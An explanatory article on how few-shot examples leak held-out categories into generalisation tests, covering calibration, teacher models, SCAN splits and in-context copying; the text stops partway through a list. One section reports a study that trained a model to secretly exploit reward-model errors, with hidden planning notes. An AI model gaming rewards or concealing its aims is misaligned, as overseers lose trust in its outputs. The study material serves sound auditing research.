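# Few-shot example leakage in tests of generalisation to held-out categories, and how to prevent it automatically

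## Testing on held-out categories with few-shot examples and teachers

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called its prompt. It reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. To find out whether a model has learned something general or only something about its training material, researchers often keep a whole category out of training and then test the model on it. The held-out category may be a class of inputs (such as questions about medicine), labels (such as the emotion fear) or behaviours (such as giving dangerous advice).

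Few-shot example leakage is one way for this test to fail. Researchers put worked examples into a prompt to show a model what to do, and the examples pass information about the held-out category to the tested model, even though the researchers claim that none reached it this way. The score may look ordinary, but it no longer shows generalisation.

Leakage in general is an old problem in machine learning. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) found surveys reporting leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had supposedly beaten decades-old statistical methods. Correcting the leaks removed the advantage, and nobody could have spotted the errors by reading the papers.

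### Why withhold a whole category

The simplest test withholds single items. For example, a model is trained on 900 medicine questions and tested on another 100. A good score rules out plain memorisation of the 900, but the model may still have learned something that holds only for medicine questions.

Research on confidence shows how much this matters. A model can learn to follow its answer with tokens such as "Confidence: 80%", which is the format that *ConfTuner* (2025) trains. The model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it marks "80%" are right, and likewise for every other figure. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $n$ answers into bins by stated confidence, and in each bin $k$, holding $n_k$ answers, compare the share that are right with the average confidence:

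$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\right|$$

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained small predictors to estimate, before a model answers, whether its answer will be right. With 500 training examples, the method lowered expected calibration error (ECE, where zero is perfect) on a new dataset from the same domain, such as another set of trivia questions. ECE fell for all five models tested, by 0.025 to 0.042 compared with a directly trained predictor. Across domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics, the gains were inconsistent. Testing only on new datasets from the same domain would therefore have overstated how well the predictors generalise.

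Other methods do transfer across domains. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), confidence learned on mathematical reasoning carried over to factual questions. *CALIBER* (2026) reports gains of varying size outside the training distribution. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it lowered ECE from the best rival method's 0.090 to 0.025 on one dataset, but only from 0.119 to 0.111 on another. Testing whether a skill transfers therefore requires held-out categories, not just new items from the training categories.

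A score on a held-out category is most informative when compared with the scores of an untrained model and a model trained on every category. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) describes models that rate the intensity of emotions in text, with one emotion at a time left out of training. On fear, the untrained model scored 58.0%, a model trained on every emotion except fear scored 70.6%, and a model trained on all of them scored 80.5%. This suggests that a little over half of the possible gain came from learning about other emotions. That interpretation holds only if fear examples played no part in producing the model, so the experimenters also removed them from the validation data, the separate examples used to choose which version of a model to keep.

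The same logic applies when a high score is a bad result. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't show the effect merely by giving more bad medical advice. Their benchmark sorts 3,202 test items into 15 subject domains and drops every item whose domain matches the training data. For instance, a model trained on insecure code isn't scored on requests for malware.

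All of this depends on how the held-out category is defined. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. They treated a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to, so they had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested. When they tested natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also excluded paraphrase datasets from training. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes a similar precaution, withholding sentence completion from training partly because it might be too close to inference. Both papers acknowledge that the boundaries between tasks are partly a matter of judgement.

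### Few-shot examples, teachers and students

A few-shot example is a worked input and output placed in the prompt. In the usual test of a base model, which has only learned to continue text, the prompt contains several solved examples to establish the format, followed by the question (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, 2026). A prompt without examples is "zero-shot". Li and Flanigan (2024) note in *Task Contamination* that this term sometimes meant predicting classes that never appeared in training, but now usually means that the model has seen no examples of the task. Both meanings assume that the model has had no prior exposure, but its original training on web text may already have included the classes or examples of the task.

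Few-shot examples are also used to make training data. A teacher is a model whose outputs or probabilities train another model, the student. The researcher shows the teacher a handful of examples and asks for many more like them. A prompt in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) has a slot for the examples, with instructions to infer their task style, answer format and expected level of reasoning, then write new items in the same manner. In *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025), a study of automatic grading, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a prompt containing one to three examples picked at random from their training or validation data. They added a thousand of the resulting items to the data for a smaller Llama model, at a cost of 45 cents.

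People include few-shot examples in a prompt because the examples influence the output, so a carelessly chosen example can leak a held-out category into that output.

### Two routes for a leak

Leakage is direct when the leaking example is in the tested model's own prompt, where the model can use it during the test. Examples in the prompt can strongly affect the model's answers. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports classification tests in which all eight examples had the same label, such as "dog", while the test items belonged to the other class. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 0%, against 86% in a shuffled control. These examples pushed the model towards wrong answers, but examples that happen to point towards the right answers for a held-out category could presumably raise a score in the same way.

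The indirect route has more steps:

1. The leaking example sits in the teacher's prompt.
2. The teacher writes training data that reproduce some feature of the example.
3. The student learns that feature from the data.
4. The student meets the held-out category at test time, with nothing suspicious in its own prompt.

Inspecting the student's prompt will therefore reveal no leakage, and inspecting the training data may not either, because the feature can be as slight as stating lower confidence on a certain type of question.

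Such habits do reach students. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained three students from the same starting model on the same kind of material, varying only the source of their confidence labels. The labels determined each student's pattern of confidence, even outside the training domain. Honest generalisation also requires what a student learns to carry over to new domains, so a leak on the indirect route is hard to distinguish from it.

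In *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) trained models on multi-step tasks, such as guessing a hidden object from 17 categories, and withheld some categories at random. A teacher model then wrote extra training conversations, each of which began with the first two steps of a real conversation from a training category. For this reason, they state that the synthetic data leak nothing about the held-out categories. But the teacher's prompt also contains a representative example conversation, and the rule about opening steps doesn't cover it. If musical instruments were held out and that example were about a violin, the prompt would leak a held-out category even though every opening obeyed the rule.

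Their design has another gap, unrelated to the few-shot examples. The validation conversations come from the same held-out categories as the test, and the training algorithm, as printed, updates the model on those conversations, so the categories are held out of only one part of the training.

### The running example

In a hypothetical study, a student model learns to state how sure it is when it answers questions on ten subjects, including history, law, cookery and gardening. The researchers then test it on two held-out subjects, medicine and astronomy. They want to claim that the student has learned to judge its own certainty, and that this skill extends to subjects it never trained on.

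Real studies use this design. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then tested it on multiplication and division and on questions with several right answers. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models on about 20,000 questions and tested them across the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark. The training set contained almost nothing from the social sciences, yet the confidence estimates worked about as well there as elsewhere.

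In the invented study, a teacher writes the training data, and its prompt contains four examples. Three are plain questions on history, law and cookery, with stated confidences of 80% or more. The fourth, on gardening, is about how much dried valerian root to put in a cup of tea. Its answer is a teaspoon, with a stated confidence of 60%, followed by advice to check the dose with a doctor.

Searching the four examples for "medicine", "astronomy", "medical" and "medication" finds nothing. A stricter check on wording would do no better. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), for example, removed any training prompt that shared a run of 14 tokens or words (a "14-gram") with a test item, but the gardening example need not share such a run with any medicine question. The example is labelled as a permitted subject, yet it shows the teacher how to handle a question about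 what a substance does to a body, by stating a lower confidence and sending the reader to a doctor. The teacher may repeat this pattern wherever the ten subjects touch on health, as in a cookery question about food poisoning, and the student may learn it from there.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the student would otherwise state 80% confidence on every medicine question and gets 60% of them right. All its answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.20. Now suppose it has learned to state 60% whenever doses or doctors come up, and that it does this on every medicine question. The ECE falls to zero, so the student appears perfectly calibrated in a subject it wasn't trained on, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

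These numbers are extreme, but the mechanism is realistic. Lin and colleagues included a baseline that assigned every question the same confidence, chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division, its calibration error, by a measure close to the ECE, was 8.5%, against 19.0% for the model trained to state its confidence in words. The baseline did well because these questions happened to be about as hard as the training questions. On questions with several right answers, which GPT-3 answered correctly more often, the baseline's error was 31.1%, against 16.4% for the trained model.

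Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the shortcut with a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Someone who knows her error rate in each language can guess how likely she is to be wrong by recognising the language, without understanding a word. To see how far their models relied on this shortcut, they replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original labels, so that only the content of the questions could predict the labels. The resulting model did surprisingly well but clearly worse than the normal one. Their normal models had evidently learned more than the error rate for each kind of question, though those rates alone predicted the labels fairly well. In the invented study, the gardening example may give the model the error rate for medicine.

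One sentence in one of four examples may also have no effect among thousands of training items. Astronomy gives a rough first comparison, since none of the four examples is close to it. Good calibration on medicine but not on astronomy would be a reason to recheck the teacher's prompt, although the two subjects could differ for other reasons.

### Leakage depends on the claim

The same gardening example would be harmless if the researchers claimed only that a model can state its confidence on medicine questions after a few examples. They would then be testing whether the model can learn from examples of the category, so they could even put medicine questions in the prompt, as long as these were not the test items.

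Wei and colleagues made both zero-shot and few-shot claims using the same division of tasks. In their main experiments, they gave the model instructions for a withheld task but no examples. In a further experiment, they added up to 16 examples of the withheld task to the prompt, at test time only, and scores rose on every cluster. The higher scores are sound evidence of few-shot ability, but reporting them as zero-shot results would be a clear case of leakage.

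Whether a teacher's prompt leaks the held-out categories can likewise depend on the claim being tested. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compares two prompts for generating data to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and can serve as a monitor. The general prompt only defines the concept to detect, while the detailed prompt adds a paragraph listing the kinds of conversation on which the probe will be scored. Adding that paragraph is sensible when an operator knows what traffic the monitor will face, but the results then can't show that the monitor copes with kinds of conversation nobody had described to the teacher.

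A study therefore has to state its claim precisely before anyone can check it for leaks, and the claim has to cover the teacher's prompt as well as the student's. In the invented study, the researchers might claim that nothing about medicine or astronomy entered the training data or any prompt used to write it. The gardening example makes that claim false. They could truthfully make the weaker claim that no training question was labelled "medicine", but readers then couldn't tell whether the student judges its own certainty or has learned to be cautious about doses.

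## What must be withheld: words, categories, combinations and sources

A claim about a held-out category has the form "the model does X on category C without being exposed to C through routes R". In the invented study, X is stating well-calibrated confidence, C is medicine and astronomy, and R includes the training data and every prompt used to produce it. Leakage is information about C that reaches the tested model through a route in R.

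Kapoor and Narayanan also define leakage relative to the claim a study makes. For them, leakage is a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts. It arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data, and it is absent from the distribution that the claim is about.

Dates give the simplest case. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) deals with backtesting, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. A factual statement $c$ leaks if it became publicly knowable only after the reference date $t_{\text{ref}}$:

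$$\ell(c; t_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbf{1}[\tau(c) > t_{\text{ref}}]$$

Here $\tau(c)$ is the earliest date on which anyone could have known $c$ from public sources, and a value of 1 means a leak. An election result announced in November is a leak in a forecast dated October but not in one dated December. A timeless definition, such as the formula for a scoring rule, is never a leak. In medicine there is no such date to look up, so the researchers have to decide where the boundary lies.

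Reinforcement learning, which strengthens model outputs that earn a reward, can leak held-out facts in a way that is easy to overlook. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) points out that these facts can surface in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the answer earns a reward, training reinforces them, even though no one put them in the data. To prevent this, the researchers gave the training and held-out parts of one dataset different prompt prefixes, which kept held-out names out of the model's reasoning during training. They didn't do this for a second dataset, and argued from its scores that leaked reasoning had played no part there.

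Four kinds of content can leak:

| Kind of leak | What the example contains | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Token leak | A withheld word or string | A law question containing "medication" |
| Category leak | An item from the held-out category, or a description of it, without any withheld word | The gardening question about valerian tea |
| Combination leak | A withheld combination whose parts are all allowed | A multiple-choice law question, if the study allows law and multiple choice but withholds the two together |
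| Source leak | Material from the same person, document, template or seed sentence as a test item | A cookery question from the same herbal handbook as a medicine test question |

Choosing among clean examples by their held-out scores leaks too, and freezing the examples in advance is the remedy for that.

### Words and categories

Whether a text contains a token leak depends on the list of withheld words. The invented study searched for only four words, so it would miss "dosage". Adding synonyms helps, and a list that included "dose" and "doctor" would have caught the valerian example. But the teacher's prompt could make the same point without a medical word, for example with "ask someone qualified before drinking a second cup". A synonym missing from the list is a category leak, and finding it takes a person or a model that classifies text by meaning.

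Longer lists also produce false alarms. If "star" is on the list for astronomy, a recipe with star anise counts as a token leak, although it carries no information about astronomy. Replacing the recipe is usually easier than deciding whether to make an exception for it.

For category leaks, someone has to decide which examples belong to the held-out category. One workable test is whether an example could serve as a test item for that category. A question about how much valerian to take would fit into a medicine test, so it belongs to medicine whatever its label. It also belongs to gardening, but an item in two categories must be withheld if either category is held out. Otherwise a study could admit any medical question by labelling it as another subject.

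Withholding a category means withholding its subcategories too, so a test that withholds medicine must also withhold pharmacology and dentistry. Veterinary medicine and nutrition are harder to decide, because a study may list them as separate subjects although they share medicine's questions about doses. Wei and colleagues faced a similar problem when they excluded paraphrase datasets before testing natural language inference. Researchers could instead withhold only cardiology, but they would then be making the weaker claim that the model generalises to an unfamiliar branch of a familiar subject.

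A label can also appear in a list of options. If the student must sort questions by subject and its prompt lists all twelve subjects, "medicine" and "astronomy" are token leaks when R includes that prompt. But the model can hardly choose a label that the prompt omits, so the researchers should state in their claim that the model recognises medicine questions when it is given the subject's name but no examples.

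That excuse doesn't apply to the teacher's prompt. Even the instruction "do not write about medicine or astronomy" puts both words into a prompt that the researchers claim was free of them. They can instead list the ten permitted subjects and screen the output afterwards.

### Combinations of permitted parts

Some studies withhold a combination. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, give the conditions for a clean test of this kind:

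$$\text{combinations}_{\text{train}} \cap \text{combinations}_{\text{test}} = \varnothing$$

$$\text{parts}_{\text{test}} \subseteq \text{parts}_{\text{train}}, \qquad \text{rules}_{\text{test}} \subseteq \text{rules}_{\text{train}}$$

The training and test sets share no combinations, but every part in the test set, and every rule for joining parts, also appears in training. Without this overlap, a failure might only mean that the model had never learned one of the words.

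An early experiment shows how much depends on the exact combination withheld. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) used SCAN, a dataset of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump right" means turning right and jumping once, and "jump around right" means doing so four times. The model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network than the transformers behind current language models, and was trained only on SCAN.

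| Withheld from training | Accuracy on the withheld commands |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" only | 98.43% |
| "opposite right" with any verb | 47.62% |
| "right" directly after any verb | 23.49% |
| "around right" with any verb | 2.46% |

The network handled "jump around right" almost perfectly when it had seen "walk", "run" and "look" with "around right". It failed almost completely when it had seen no verb with "around right", although its training included "around left" with every verb and "right" in many other commands. The first result is evidence only that the network can extend a known pattern to another verb, not that it can work out what "around right" means from "around" and "right".

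"Turn" behaves differently from the other verbs in SCAN, so Loula and colleagues removed commands such as "turn around right" from both training and test, after finding that this raised accuracy. The removal also made the test cleaner, because "turn around right" contains the pair of words that the strictest condition withholds.

In follow-up experiments, they put some commands with the withheld pattern back into the training data and tested the network on "jump around right". Adding about 1,100 commands with a single other verb was enough for nearly perfect accuracy. They then tried smaller random samples of commands containing "look around right". Accuracy reached about 70% with 64 of these and peaked with 512. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, list 15,225 training commands for the "around right" split, so adding 64 increases the training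 data by about 0.4%. A combination leak can thus change the result even when it is a tiny part of the data. However, these were direct training examples for a small network, and the experiment doesn't show how many examples in a teacher's prompt would have the same effect.

Later scores on "around right" vary widely. Katrapati and Shrivastava reached only about 20% with a small transformer and templates they extracted automatically from the training commands. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports 82% for GECA, a method that makes extra training data. GECA finds recurring templates in the training set and fills them with fragments from similar contexts (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020, *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*).

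GECA is a hard case for the definition because it could generate "around right" commands. If it does, the network is trained on the combination, and it would be false to claim otherwise. The researchers could still claim that the whole procedure, including GECA, derived the combination from clean data. Researchers who use a language model as teacher can't easily claim this, because the teacher was trained on far more than the study's training set.

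Prior training also helps. Furrer and colleagues found that pretraining on general text improved results on every SCAN split that withholds a word, phrase or template. It nearly solved the new-verb task but helped less with withheld phrases and templates. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021), a pretrained model beat the same architecture trained from scratch by an average of about 22 percentage points across several splits, including "around right". In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) showed that simple changes to the training data were enough for standard models to use a new word almost perfectly.

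Other splits are still difficult for fairly small models. Fu and Liu fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on SCAN, and the models scored 69% to 79% on the "turn left" split but only 12% to 23% on commands longer than those in training. *Information Structure in Mappings* reports that GECA scores below 52% on splits that keep the frequencies of individual rules similar in training and test but make the combinations as different as possible.

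Some of the highest scores come from systems that receive SCAN material at test time. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on the full task and nearly perfect results on every split, for a system that was trained on randomly generated grammars but uses a library of SCAN schemas when it answers. A reader would need to check whether the library contains "around right" before citing the score as evidence of generalisation to that pair.

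Few-shot prompts also need to be checked for withheld combinations. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports 99.7% accuracy on every SCAN split, using OpenAI's code-davinci-002 with no further training. One prompt has eight examples of breaking a long command into shorter ones, and another has 14 examples of turning commands into actions. The second set is meant to cover everything that SCAN commands can mean. This is fair for the paper's claim that a model can solve SCAN from a few examples. But one of the eight examples is "look around right thrice and walk", so the score isn't evidence that the model can combine "around" and "right" without having seen them together.

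The same example causes trouble for the length split, on which the paper reports its main SCAN result. Training commands in that split need at most 22 actions. "Look around right thrice and walk" needs 25, so it would fall on the test side. The prompt shows only how to break the command down, not the resulting actions, but this still exposes a pattern missing from the training side. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) notes that the training side contains no command of the form "look around right thrice", with any verb or direction, and that this form appears in about 80% of the test. The length split therefore withholds a combination as well as length.

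*Route-and-Reason* (2025), a paper on directing work between language models, uses "jump around right" as a worked example. Such a prompt may be harmless in its own study, but reusing it in a test of "around right" would show the model the phrase that should be withheld.

### Material from the same source

A few-shot example and a test item can come from the same person or the same original sentence even if they share no category and few words. *Prompting is not enough* (Modenesi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of leak in its own few-shot examples. The study used 21 recordings of surgeons talking with the families of 19 patients, two of whom had two recordings each. A language model labelled short segments of speech for signs of shared decision-making, and one version of its prompt included four labelled segments as examples.

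When only the recording under test was excluded, the prompt could still contain a segment from the same patient's other recording, as happened for 3 of the 21 recordings. Excluding the patient fixed the first model's test, but a less obvious leak remained because a second model learned from the first one's stored predictions. If patient A is held out and patient B is in the second model's training set, the prompt that produced B's predictions could contain a labelled segment from A, so A's labels could influence the training data. Modenesi and colleagues found this in 3 of 19 rounds of testing. They didn't estimate its effect on the scores, but left the affected results out of their main comparison.

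Templates can produce the same failure on a much larger scale. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, set out to build a classifier that judges how urgent a case is from a patient's own description in Kinyarwanda. The first dataset had a million rows in four languages. A program made them by placing 184 short symptom phrases into interchangeable openings, time expressions and closing lines. One of the two evaluation splits withheld whole "families" of rows, and its record file contained these figures:

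- rows with exactly the same text in training and evaluation: 0
- families in both training and evaluation: 0
- evaluation rows built on a phrase that also appeared in training: 114,321 out of 114,321

The urgency label came from the phrase, so a classifier could predict the label from the phrase alone. The file had included the third figure from the start, but only the two zeros had received attention.

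This dataset came from templates, not a few-shot teacher, but a teacher that writes many variations on a few examples could plausibly create the same structure. If the invented study's teacher wrote both the training and the test questions from one set of examples, the two sets of questions could share an underlying question without sharing a sentence.

Bayizere found a subtler case in the next version. Most concepts had one phrase in the patient's voice and another in a carer's. For example, "I have a fever and a rash" and "my child has a fever and a rash" describe the same problem and have the same label. An early split put the two phrases in different groups for 60 of 61 concepts, although no script reproduces that count. The two Kinyarwanda phrases for fever with a rash had a word overlap of 0.40, where 1 means identical sets of words. This was below the near-duplicate check's threshold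 of 0.85. Bayizere therefore stopped relying on similarity and kept the phrases together using the authoring record, which lists the phrases for each concept. If the record names a phrase that isn't in the dataset, the program halts, because skipping it silently could reopen the leak.

Grouping by source gives a smaller count of independent test items, but counting every row overstates how many there are. A later KinyaMed evaluation set, for example, had 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Researchers can make the difference clear by reporting the number of sources beside the number of rows.

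### Behaviours described but not demonstrated

A study may also deliberately let the model learn about the held-out categories from one source. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that does whatever it believes reward models score highly. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, in place of human raters. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 synthetic documents that presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first through demonstrations and then through reinforcement learning, and held out the other five.

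The other five were for testing. They included putting a colour word into Spanish answers and adding verses about the poem itself to a poem the user had asked for. When the model had a chance to exploit one of them, it did so 17% of the time before any of this training, 20% after the documents, 34% after the demonstrations and 45% after reinforcement learning.

The result supports the claim that a model can exploit errors it has read about, even without seeing demonstrations of exploiting them. It doesn't support the claim that a model can exploit errors it has never encountered, because the documents describe the errors and would be a category leak in a test of that claim. Marks and colleagues make only the first, narrower claim. Their design needs the documents because a model can't deliberately produce the particular features a reward model scores highly without information about what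 they are.

Even the narrower claim fails if the demonstrations contain the test errors. The teacher that wrote them was a version of the model that had already been trained on text about all 52 errors, and it was instructed to maximise its reward, so it could exploit a test error without any example in its prompt. The researchers therefore had Claude 3.6 Sonnet screen the demonstrations, and dropped every one in which a test error could have applied, whether or not it did. This removed every Spanish answer, even a chocolate recipe that exploited only a permitted error. This is the strict rule for items in two categories, and it discards a lot of data. Together with a filter for answers that admitted the hidden aim, it reduced 98,211 demonstrations to 74,177.

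A manual review found that the screening had missed a few demonstrations that exploited test errors. A separate cleaning step, meant to remove the teacher's hidden planning notes, left their tags in 44 of about 70,000 samples.

Marks and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether leaked demonstrations explained the result. Without the documents, exploitation of the test errors rose only from 17% to 20%. That model also learned the 47 permitted errors poorly, so the documents might only have made it easier to learn from leaked demonstrations. In the second experiment, they kept the documents and skipped the demonstrations, and exploitation of the test errors still rose.

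This makes leaked demonstrations an unlikely main cause. But nobody filtered the answers produced during reinforcement learning, so an answer that exploited both a permitted error and a test error could earn a reward. Marks and colleagues suspect that if the two did occur together, it was because the model had linked both to a general tendency to please reward models. Filtering those answers too would have tested the narrow claim more directly.

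An open replication suggests that imperfect screening can also lower a score. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. They withheld five errors and dropped any later training example in which one of them applied or could have applied. Compared with training on the documents alone, further training on pairs of better and worse answers made the model exploit the withheld errors more often, while further training to imitate the high-scoring answers made it exploit them less often.

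One possible explanation, from Sheshadri and colleagues, is that their screening model was better at spotting the use of an error than a missed chance to use one. The examples it failed to remove would then mostly be ones where a withheld error could have been exploited but wasn't, and training on them would teach a model not to exploit such errors. If so, these examples leaked information about the withheld behaviour without containing any instance of it, and a low score on a held-out category doesn't prove that the training data were free of leaks.

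## How examples in the tested model's own prompt leak

Suppose the researchers in the invented study put their four examples in the student's prompt at test time. The examples can then leak into the student's answers directly, rather than through training. What leaks depends on how the student reuses text in its context.

### Matching, copying and recent labels

A transformer contains many attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If the prompt contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head predicts B. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), this takes two layers. The first records at B that A came before it, and the second uses that record to find B and copy it.

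Few-shot examples rarely repeat a test item word for word, so the matching also has to work on meaning. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how this happens in three models of three to four billion parameters. A typical prompt listed short sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints, and ended with a new sentence to label. The models work roughly as follows:

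1. At each label, about twenty heads record the class of the sentence before it.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads compare that class with the recorded ones and copy the labels that match.

A category leak can steer the answer because the model matches examples by class. An example's class mattered far more than its wording. In one test, replacing the sentence in a single example with one from the other class cut the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18, while using a different sentence from the same class changed the odds by less than 10%. Changing the class had a much smaller effect in the Llama model.

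A single stray example may be enough to leak a held-out category. Qwen3-4B seldom gave any label when every label in the prompt appeared only once, but when the other labels repeated, it could retrieve a label that had appeared only once.

Models can also copy a meaning without copying the word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found attention heads that copy whole words as units of meaning, alongside heads that copy individual tokens. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

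The order of the examples can also determine whether a leak shows up in the score. The heads that copy labels favour recent examples, and Gao and Gao found about two dozen other heads that counteract the latest label. Disabling these raised the odds of the right answer about fourfold on average, but left the model biased towards whichever label came last. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that this bias arises partly because models represent nearby texts more similarly, so the last examples match the test item best. In *In-Context Fixation*, one correct example placed after seven misleading ones raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example placed first had no effect.

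Gao and Gao studied only two-class labelling with up to twelve examples. Models may handle longer tasks differently. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* also describes other routes that operate alongside this one.

### When copying replaces the rule

A model can copy an answer from the examples in its prompt instead of learning the rule they are meant to show. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, studied this with prompts that pair words with their number of vowels. One prompt gives "New York" with 2 and "Lyon" with 1, then "Florida" with a blank, where the right answer is 3. They define a copying error as a wrong answer that matches one of the examples' answers, here 2 or 1. Most of the errors that three small models made on three simple tasks were copying errors.

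To find the neurons responsible, they collected vowel-counting prompts on which a model made copying errors. For each neuron in a layer, they raised its value in 20 steps from zero to its normal level and added up its effect on the gap between the copied answers and the right one. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, using separate vowel-counting prompts to choose the layer and the share of neurons to remove, between 1% and 10%. Finally, they tested the altered models on other tasks. These are the accuracies for turning a letter into its capital after one example:

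| Model | Unchanged | Copying neurons removed | Same share removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| GPT2-Small | 24% | 53% | 34% |
| Bloom-560M | 76% | 81% | 76% |

The random control makes it unlikely that removing arbitrary neurons helps. The gains shrank with more examples, and with four, OPT-350M rose only from 92% to 97%. These are small, old models, though the method also improved Llama 2 and Llama 3 on sentiment and counting tasks.

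The definition counts only errors, so it misses copied answers that happen to be right, which are the ones that inflate a score on a held-out category. It is also of little use for tasks with two labels, because when the examples show both, the model could have copied any wrong label.

### The answer, the label and the missing part

Most obviously, an example can leak the answer. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) deliberately placed a paraphrase of the test item, with its correct answer, among unrelated examples. They used models fine-tuned with examples in their prompts, for translation, database queries and similar tasks. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from the close match. Models trained with similar examples gained more, but they were also more likely to copy answers regardless of relevance in a stress test that shuffled the answers among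 the examples, a situation no deployed model would normally meet. A prompt can therefore contain the answer without raising the score, so an unremarkable score is weak evidence that the prompt was free of leaks.

An example can also reveal that a label exists. *In-Context Fixation* includes a test with four labels (dog, cat, bird and fish). When the examples used only the last three, Pythia-1B labelled 1% of the dog descriptions correctly and Llama-3.2-1B 44%. When the examples had randomly assigned labels, so that "dog" appeared but wasn't reliably paired with dogs, accuracy was 46% and 73%. Much of the improvement in these two models therefore seems to come from learning that "dog" was an available answer. Qwen3-8B didn't follow this pattern, giving "dog" a lower probability with random labels (0.31) than with the label left out (0.41).

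For withheld combinations, the example may supply the part that the model was supposed to work out. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested a model of 150 million parameters on puzzles made of small coloured grids. The model has to infer each puzzle's rule from examples, with no change to its weights. After training had finished, they generated new puzzles and ran the same 24 test inputs with two sets of examples. One set stopped at a length or depth of three or four. The other included one example at the full length or depth of the test. The table counts a puzzle as solved if either of two attempts was right:

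| Test | Examples stop short | One example at full size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering eight bars by height | 0 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Finding cells inside five nested frames | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

In a study that withheld length eight and claimed its model extrapolates to it, that one example would have raised the score from 0% to 54%. Engdahl and colleagues, who made no such claim, added the example to find out whether the model was failing to extrapolate or failing to carry out the task.

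The ordering result is stronger than the nesting result. Counting only first attempts, ordering still rose from 0 to 12, but nesting rose only from 15 to 16. In an earlier run, only 3 of 24 outputs for eight bars had the right dimensions, so the added example may have helped mainly by showing how large the answer should be, which would still be a leak in a test of length.

Such help wasn't always necessary. Given examples of lines extended by one to three cells, the model extended lines correctly at every distance tested, up to eight. A prompt whose examples cover only the shorter distances can therefore still produce a high score, and in that case the score is evidence of extrapolation.

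### Selectors that look for the missing part

Many systems choose new examples for each test item instead of using a fixed set. Some choose them to cover the parts that the answer will need, which can undo a held-out split. An early version is Cover-LS, from Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*. Its task is to turn requests, such as one for a meeting with somebody's reports, into short programs. Cover-LS works like this:

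1. A smaller model, trained on the example pool, drafts several likely programs for the test request.
2. The algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments and sorts them from largest to smallest.
3. For each fragment not yet covered, it retrieves the most similar pool example that contains it. It then crosses off every fragment in that example and removes other examples with the same template from the pool.
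4. It repeats this until it has enough examples, 24 in the main experiments.

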